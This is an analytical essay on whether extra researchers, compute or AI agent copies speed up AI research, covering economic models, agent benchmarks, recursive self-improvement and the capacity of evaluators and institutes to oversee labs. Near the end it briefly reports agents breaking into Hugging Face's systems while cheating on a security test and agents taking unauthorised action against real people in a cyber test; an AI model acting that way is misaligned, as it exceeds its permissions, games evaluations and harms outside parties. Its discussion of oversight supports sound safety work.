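Twice the effort gives twice the progress if the exponent is 1, but only 1.41 times the progress if it is 0.5. At 0.5, ten times the effort gives 3.2 times the progress. This shortfall is the parallelisation penalty, and it grows as the exponent falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the exponent the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, a term from economics.

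Nobody has measured well how the speed of AI progress depends on the number of researchers. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the history of three subfields to estimate the exponent relating research effort to the speed of progress, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average their central estimates to 1.40. Taken literally, this means there is no penalty for adding researchers, and doubling the effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume the exponent can't exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Chan and colleagues also point out that compute grew quickly over the same period,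 so some of the apparent progress in methods may have come from compute.

Historical data can't easily determine the exponent, because ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. Models usually include both effects:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × effort^λ ÷ efficiency^β

Efficiency is how much performance a lab's methods get out of a given amount of compute. λ (lambda) sets how much extra research effort speeds up efficiency gains, and β (beta) sets how quickly further gains get harder. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, researchers can use the data to estimate only the ratio λ/β, which equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A ratio of 1.4 is consistent with a λ of 1.4 and a β of 1, or with a λ of 0.5 and a β of about 0.36. Doubling its effort would initially make a lab progress 2.6 times as fast in the first case and 1.4 times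 as fast in the second.

Even the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research effort is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both. At the frontier, efficiency has risen between 2.5-fold and tenfold a year, depending on the study. Frontier labs' total staff has grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If total research effort has grown between twofold and 3.3-fold a year, the ratio, calculated from the logarithms of these growth factors, could be anything from 0.8 to 3.3.

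In this model, the lab gets through the easier ideas sooner, so its growth rate gradually falls back to what it would have been. It keeps a head start that eventually equals the time it would have needed to double its effort anyway, which is about eight to twelve months if effort grows two- to threefold a year. The size of the penalty affects how quickly the lab builds up this head start, but not its eventual length. Even eight months is longer than the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for the best open-weight models, so a follower might find the head start well worth paying for. But it would have to double its experiment compute as well as its staff.

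Forecasts of AI progress also depend on the exponent. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* tests two values in a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Doubling effort multiplies progress by 1.62 with an exponent of 0.7, but by only 1.07 with an exponent of 0.1. In the model, lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years under the "best guess" settings, and by two or three years under other settings that a commenter tried.

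### Researchers also need compute

Lab staff need chips to test their ideas. If a lab doubles its staff but not its chips, researchers may spend more time waiting for their turn. Economists often describe two inputs like these with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

research input = [w × compute^ρ + (1 − w) × researchers^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Compute and researchers are each set to 1 at their present level, and w is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a lab can keep getting more done by adding only one input, but if σ is below 1, the input that stays fixed eventually limits how much the lab can get done.

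With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

research input = 2 ÷ (1/compute + 1/researchers)

Doubling only the researchers gives 2 ÷ (1 + 1/2), or 1.33 times the research input. With unlimited researchers and the same number of chips, the 1/2 falls to zero and research input doubles. A lab could get the same increase by doubling both its researchers and its chips.

The parallelisation penalty reduces these gains further. With an exponent of 0.5, the lab that doubles only its researchers progresses 1.15 times as fast, and the lab that doubles both progresses 1.41 times as fast.

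Equal weights may overstate how much researchers contribute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If a lab spends its money sensibly, the share it spends on an input roughly indicates that input's weight. If researchers have a weight of one-third, doubling their number increases the research input to only 1.2 times its original level, and an unlimited number would increase it to at most 1.5 times.

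Chan and colleagues argue that a much larger research workforce could speed up progress a lot, since progress would probably slow dramatically if labs had a tenth of their present researchers. But the slowdown wouldn't imply the speed-up, because a lab can depend heavily on its present researchers and still gain little from having ten times as many. In the equal-weights example, cutting the researchers to a tenth reduces the research input by 82%, while multiplying them by ten raises it by only 82%.

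### Can labs replace researchers with compute?

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four labs, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If compute can easily take researchers' place, labs should have responded by using a lot more of it per employee. If labs need the two in fixed proportions, the mix should hardly have changed. The basic equation is:

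log(compute ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab uses four times as much compute per researcher when the elasticity of substitution is 2, but only 1.4 times as much when it is 0.5.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people who do no research. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using, and took training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models.

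Their figures for research compute are the weakest. They assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute that year for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

The basic equation gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labs can substitute compute for researchers fairly easily. But a lab that trains larger models may need larger experiments to find out what works. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments the lab had enough compute to run. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity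 of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

The table shows how much research input a lab would get from hiring alone at various elasticities, assuming equal weights and no change in its compute or the size of its models.

| Elasticity | Twice the researchers | Ten times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (close to the second estimate) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
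| 0.5 (the worked example) | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2.58 (the first estimate) | 1.47 | 4.61 | No limit |

The results in the last three rows are similar for a lab that doubles its staff. It would progress 33–47% faster without a parallelisation penalty, and 15–21% faster with an exponent of 0.5. The elasticity matters much more for a lab that increases its staff tenfold.

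### How far to trust the two estimates

The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. When Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of more than 0.6, so the true value could easily be below 1. When they calculate compute prices differently, the estimate falls to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies complements rather than substitutes.

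The second estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the main data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed.

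Readers of an earlier version also questioned the method's assumption that labs pay market prices and choose the cheapest mix of people and compute. Some labs get compute through partnerships, such as Amazon's with Anthropic, and pay staff largely in shares whose value has risen sharply. A fast-growing lab may also find it harder to train newcomers than to pay them. If so, we can't learn much from its mix of people and compute about how well one replaces the other.

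Better methods can also make experiments cheaper. Halving the compute an experiment needs has the same effect as halving the price of chips, but rental rates don't reflect it. Accounting for this would lower the first estimate towards 1, though probably not below it.

One reader calculated that the study's figures imply OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error doesn't bias the estimate if it is unrelated to wages and compute prices. For example, a figure that is too low by the same factor every year changes only the constant term. Outsiders can't check whether the error is unrelated to wages and compute prices.

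The history of AI research offers some evidence against a low elasticity. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while the number of researchers has grown between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. If the elasticity had been 0.5 throughout, and neither input had been especially scarce at the start, extra compute would be almost worthless by now, yet labs keep buying more. This argument is much weaker if progress depends mainly on near-frontier experiments, because frontier models have also grown enormously and labs may not be able to run many more such experiments than before.

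The disagreement therefore depends on whether a lab can learn what it needs from small experiments, and there are examples on both sides. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it on models that took roughly 10^19 FLOP to train, about a hundred-thousandth of what the largest K2 model took. The Tülu 3 team ran most of its experiments on its smallest model, and the results carried over well to larger ones. But the OPT team found that settings from small models sometimes failed on its large one. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and think that more research could make small experiments better predictors of what works at full size.

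Labs could help settle this question by publishing what they spend on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask for these figures by research area and over time, along with staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers. They doubt that anyone yet knows the right formula for combining people, AI systems and compute, and suggest directly measuring how much research output changes when one input changes.

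### Trammell's ceiling

The exponent alone implies that, with enough researchers and chips, progress can be arbitrarily fast, which is implausible. With an exponent of 0.5, a lab could make a year's progress in ten minutes if it had about 2.8 billion times its present research effort. The 2.8 billion is the square of 52,560, the number of ten-minute periods in a year.

Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. No number of engineers using today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. With an accurate simulation of the production line, they could test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

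He therefore adds a ceiling to the model. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort a lab has available and the effort it can divide, coordinate and recombine with its current tools and methods, which he calls parallelisation technology. For example, if a lab has 1,000 researchers and can coordinate up to 1,500, doubling its staff raises useful effort by half. Doubling it again adds nothing until the tools improve. Buying chips would lift the limit in the CES example, but not necessarily this one.

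One reason for the ceiling is that some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Ten such experiments in a row, each lasting a day, take ten days, no matter how many others the lab runs at the same time. Final training runs can take three months or more. A lab can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing all the possible versions would need a structure too large for light to cross within the age of the universe.

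The other reason is coordination. Researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit their findings together. Better tools let more of them do this at once, but developing those tools also takes research.

Trammell designed the model for a future in which AI systems do the research, so that each improvement in methods also increases the number of researchers. What happens then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

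1. If it rises at least as fast as the available research effort, it never gets in the way, and progress accelerates just as it would in a model without a ceiling.
2. If it rises faster than the technology itself improves but more slowly than the available effort, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
3. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may be faster than it is today but doesn't keep accelerating.

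The ceiling may not matter much to a lab that only wants to double its human staff. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers and other resources has usually held technology back more than an inability to use them in parallel. If that also holds for frontier labs, the simpler models may describe a doubling well enough and go wrong only for much larger increases. Chan and colleagues are also concerned about applying such models to large increases, because economists have tested them mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. Trammell has no measurements of the ceiling for any lab and says the question has barely been studied.

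He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently, and comparing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise that limit.

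The experiment has to separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of new ideas, which is hard to do with historical data. Giving every group the same amount of time only partly separates them, because a larger group gets further and so faces harder problems. It might be better to measure how long each group takes to reach the same target, since every group would then make the same improvement. If twice as many agents took 71% as long, the exponent would be about 0.5.

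## Would AI copies of researchers remove the limits?

Trammell's proposed experiment would be almost impossible with people, because nobody can recruit a thousand equally skilled engineers for a week. With AI agents, a lab just starts more copies of the same model. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, thinks such copying could transform companies. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines a firm whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do almost anything a person can.

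### Patel's case for copying

Companies never have enough talented people, because hiring and training them is slow. If a company's best engineer were a program, the company could run as many copies as it had computers for, all with the engineer's "tacit knowledge intact". It could also afford far more training, since a $10 million course would cost $1,000 per worker if 10,000 copies shared the result.

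Patel thinks companies could copy teams in the same way, taking a small group whose members work well together and setting a thousand duplicates to work on a thousand projects. He draws on the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. Patel also expects a central model to absorb what all the copies learn, so that no worker would need years to catch up with colleagues.

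The physicist Xiao-Liang Qi (2026) argues in *The Agentification of Scientific Research* that language models can learn some of the tacit knowledge that papers leave out from records of how people work. Qi suggests that scientists could publish an AI agent alongside a paper, which readers could ask why the researchers chose a certain approximation. Such an agent would have been useful to the British laser builders of 1971, but they could have learned about the transformer's properties from it only if someone had recorded them.

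Patel says he is 25% sure that his picture is roughly right. The picture also assumes a model that already has the skills worth copying. In a later essay, *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, he writes that most jobs require a lot of company-specific knowledge, which AI systems can't yet pick up reliably and efficiently. If a lab runs a thousand copies of a current model, they can therefore all draw on the published literature, but none has the information to explain why last month's training run failed unless someone provides the notes.

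### A thousand copies of the same mistake

Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a flaw in an experiment. If three reviewers make mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%, but if they are copies that miss it for the same reason, the chance is still 20%. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because a model's answers vary between runs and a lab can give each copy different instructions. Qi thinks AI will need diverse ideas to make original discoveries.

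The copies also need compute to run on, and they have to wait for experiments to finish. Patel accepts the first limit, writing that once a company has one top engineer, another copy "costs pennies" and compute becomes the only scarce input. But an AI researcher uses compute for experiments as well as for thinking, and the experiments can need much more of it.

### What five AI researchers expected

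Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy would have the employee's skills and think 30 times as fast, so the company would have 900 times as much thinking to apply to its research.

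| Researcher | Normal progress, and how long it would take with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2 years; 30 years in 10 years | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 years | 10 times, then about 3 times |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year; 10 years in 1 or 2 years | 3 times, then 5 to 10 times |

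Forethought summarises this as progress between 2 and 20 times faster. Treating the extra thinking as research effort in the power law used for the parallelisation penalty gives an exponent of only 0.10 to 0.44, which reflects every obstacle, including the shortage of chips. The CES formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed number of chips gives a speed-up of just under two, close to the low end of Forethought's range.

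Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so more thinking wouldn't help enormously.

They disagreed mostly about how much experiment compute labs waste. One thought that removing every bug would speed up experiments by only 5%, while two others thought the gain could be as much as fivefold. Their guesses about the gain from better allocation of staff and machines ranged from 5% to a hundredfold. The more of its experiments a lab wastes, the more it has to gain from copies that plan each one carefully, watch it constantly and stop it early if it is going badly.

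Copies could also write the code for many more small experiments. But one researcher pointed out that some methods work only on large models. Training on human feedback, for example, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3. Another researcher described a version of Brooks's law, in which the copies slow one another down with code to review.

These are guesses by five people the interviewers knew through their professional networks, who probably expected faster progress than most researchers do. The scenario was also generous in giving the company free computers to run its copies. A real lab would have to take those chips from experiments or customers, or buy more.

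### When is an agent better value than a person?

By 2026, agents were good enough to test. In July, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would make equal progress. Below that budget, the agent would make more progress than the human, and above it, less.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

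Two leading contributors said they had spent an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together saved 9.8% of the training time. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other improvements and arrived at about 16 hours of work per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The horizon is then the budget h at which:

agent's improvement in per cent = h ÷ $2,500

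METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and let them work for up to five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their programs, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, about as much as one or two human contributions.

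The dollar figures depend heavily on how much human work a 1% gain takes, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost is probably higher than $2,500, because METR didn't count the earlier research that contributors drew on, or the roughly 500 hours one contributor spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas. On the other hand, the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. He called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data.

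### Why not run the agent twice?

Running an agent twice does not double the gain, even if $1,000 spent on the agent buys more than $1,000 spent on a person. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR compare the agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed. A second identical robot would find only apples it can't reach. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, quotes their estimate that in March 2026 an agent could find improvements worth about a week of professional work, but that a second run would not add another week's worth.

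This is a much tighter limit than Patel has in mind. In the apple-picking model, a lab gains more from a slightly better AI than from a thousand more copies of the one it has. Copies are still useful when a lab has many trees, meaning separate areas of work to improve. It could assign one agent to its data pipeline, another to its network software and a third to its tests, and each might find a week's worth of easy gains.

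Experiments made up around 70–90% of the spending in most of METR's runs, even though each full test of the program took less than two minutes. A thousand agents, each spending $10,000 every five days, would cost about $730 million a year, mostly for experiments. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful and that a better one would cost much less. But frontier models require far larger experiments than NanoGPT does.

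Each of the two human contributors had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." When experiments are this cheap, agents should have their best chance of making up for a lack of insight by running many trials. But GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its program, most of them combinations of the same few settings, and gained about 1%.

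### Can agents answer an open research question?

The speedrun gives agents a clear score to improve, but much research has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for chips to write a paper on each question. Members of the original teams then reviewed the results.

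The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis et al. had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' own. They then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours and wrote papers about what didn't work. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents also asked for comments from AI reviewers, who found many of the faults that the human experts later did, but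 the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

More copies would probably not have saved these papers. Both agents could already start helpers with no memory of the failed attempts. They routinely used these helpers for other jobs, but rarely to start again. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes, but instead of underspending, it ran out of money with almost 100 hours left. So even a team of models from two companies might have had the same weaknesses.

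A lab could make the agents start from scratch a hundred times and keep the best paper, but it would need a reliable way to identify that paper. The agents never accepted a draft in their own reviews, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewing model would have accepted a good one.

The study included only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Some of the researchers who led the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which they say could have affected the design. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. In the TasteVal results, newer models did much better at planning experiments on well-defined problems, so an agent might already do better on these questions too. The study is good evidence of what agents found hard in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence of how long they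 will find it hard.

### The labs' own figures

Labs can watch agents work on real frontier research, but the figures they publish mostly measure activity. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it gave no starting figure, so the share could still be small.

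More code also means more code to check. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If people still do a fraction h of the original work at their old speed, and AI does the rest s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

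If checking code and deciding what to build used to take a fifth of the time, even agents that did everything else instantly would make the lab only five times as fast.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has sketched a future in which people still set the direction of research but 100-person companies do the work of 100,000-person ones. By Amdahl's law, this thousandfold gain would require people to do no more than a thousandth of the original work, so they would have to hand over nearly all of the checking as well as the coding. That might be possible eventually, but a lab whose staff can't keep up with reviewing code is still far from it.

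### Could the gains feed on themselves?

Even if copies of today's models add little, they might help build a better model, whose copies would then add more. Cunningham and colleagues try to work out when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires:

return to research × research gain per capability point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

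They measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They set the return to research, the ratio λ/β from the model of efficiency growth, at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle term therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

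They then compare this threshold with progress so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, the same 16-point gain would have had to make them more than nine times as productive.

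Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and small changes to it can reverse the answer. With the highest estimate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year, and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7% per point, below the estimated gain of 9%. But if the true productivity gain is twofold, as the highest figure in METR's survey suggests, each point adds only about 4%, which is below both thresholds. Helping engineers also raises total research effort by less than it raises their own output, because much of that effort consists of experiments. The gain per point seems to be rising, so a loop that is too weak today might become strong enough later.

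Such an acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model has two processes that each use half the compute, and agents can improve only one. Even if they reduce that process's compute to zero, the lab becomes only twice as efficient. Agents might also get very good at research that can be scored clearly and much less good at everything else, in which case AI research would speed up without much benefit to the wider economy. And if better methods give their full benefit only in larger models, as some evidence suggests, a lab with a fixed number of chips would gradually run out of ways to use them.

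Each cycle of self-improvement also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in a model and the faster research that results, and allows for part of the gain to be lost during development. If a lab needs three months to train a new model, copies of the old one have to do the research until it is ready.

### What copying does for each kind of lab

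For work that current models can do, copying largely removes the trouble of hiring, training and keeping staff. Unlike some of Meta's most expensive recruits, a copy doesn't leave for a competitor, and it can read a project's notes in minutes, whereas a new colleague would need weeks of other people's time. Copying helps much less with the wait for experiments, the shortage of chips, mistakes that all copies share and the choice of what to work on.

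A lab that wants to catch up should therefore gain the most. It has a known target, and much of the remaining work is engineering, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study handled well. The researchers also report that agents can now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago. A lab that wants to advance the frontier has to pick the right question and recognise when an approach has failed, and the same agents were bad at both. A lab that only wants to work faster will gain until its experiments or human reviewers can't keep up.

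The lab that owns the best model decides who else can copy it. Patel expects secrets to become more valuable when labour is cheap. For example, General Motors can hire as many Tesla engineers as it likes without getting Tesla's self-driving model or the driving data behind it. AI labs have started to guard their research models in a similar way. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Outsiders can use the model for most other work, but rivals can't use its full research ability to build a competitor.

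## Can oversight of AI be expanded by copying teams?

A lab that keeps its strongest research models from rivals also decides which outside testers can examine them. This makes it harder to expand oversight capacity (the people, tools and access available to test, audit and monitor AI systems and their developers), because money can buy only part of that capacity.

| Need | Purpose | Can money buy it? |
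|---|---|---|
| Skilled evaluators | Design tests and notice when a result is misleading | Partly, though labs want the same people |
| Compute | Run long tests and repeat them | Yes |
| Access | Examine unreleased models and internal records | No, the developer has to grant it or the law has to require it |
| Independence | Report bad news about the developer | No, and the developer's money can weaken it |
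| Authority | Make the developer act on the findings | No, it comes from law or contract |

Compute matters more in testing than it used to, because many tests now give an AI agent a long task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more compute. In July 2026, AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

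Access matters because a model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a security test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research tests models for labs and wanted to work inside them, so it stood to benefit from this argument, but no test of a finished model can show how a company responds to warnings.

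### What public bodies have to work with

AISI, a research organisation inside the British government, reported in June 2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, so it grew about 1.8-fold a year, slightly slower than the two- to threefold growth at frontier labs. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

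Several of AISI's leaders came from the labs. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. AISI can't have recruited them by paying more than the labs, since Meta reportedly offered individual researchers more than AISI's whole annual budget. But it can offer early access to several companies' unreleased models, which no single lab can.

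AISI's £66 million budget is tiny by the standards of the companies it tests. At about $1.3 to the pound, it would cover roughly two days of Anthropic's rent for SpaceX's data centres. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has even less, $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That is an opinion column, so its figure is less reliable than AISI's own.

A small budget would matter more if the law made CAISI's tests compulsory. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI would evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that such a requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace. Anthropic has proposed stricter rules that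 would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

AISI relies largely on voluntary agreements with developers. The European Union's AI Office has more formal power, because the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers. Using those powers still requires people who can interpret the documents and test results.

METR is a non-profit without a government's money or legal powers, but it has had unusually good access to AI companies' systems and information. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. This was a one-month pilot, and the companies could have refused to take part.

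The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's work as a blueprint for other governments. Some of it is easy to copy, since anyone can download Inspect, AISI's testing software, and AISI has released parts of the research software behind its evaluations. Harder parts to copy include the tacit knowledge needed to tell when a test has gone wrong and the secure systems that dangerous tests require. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations.

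A second institute would be worth having even if it tested the same models as the first, because little of its work is wasted when each team is likely to miss a well-hidden flaw. But teams that use the same software and tests aren't fully independent, so a new institute adds less if it is set up the easiest way, by copying them from an existing one.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to the plan, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on independent auditors or evaluators.

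Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangements in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November. The companies and evaluators described these terms:

| Lab | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Risk report chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
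| Anthropic | Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Paid by Anthropic, at an early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
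| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access. It has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

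OpenAI's terms are narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees the company hasn't approved in advance.

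Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. His conclusion seems right, since the evaluators need permission to talk to OpenAI's staff, which few employees need.

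Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's six-person team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had more than 4,700 employees in March 2026, or nearly 800 for each evaluator. Most of those employees don't make decisions that METR needs to review, but six people would still struggle to follow the ones who do.

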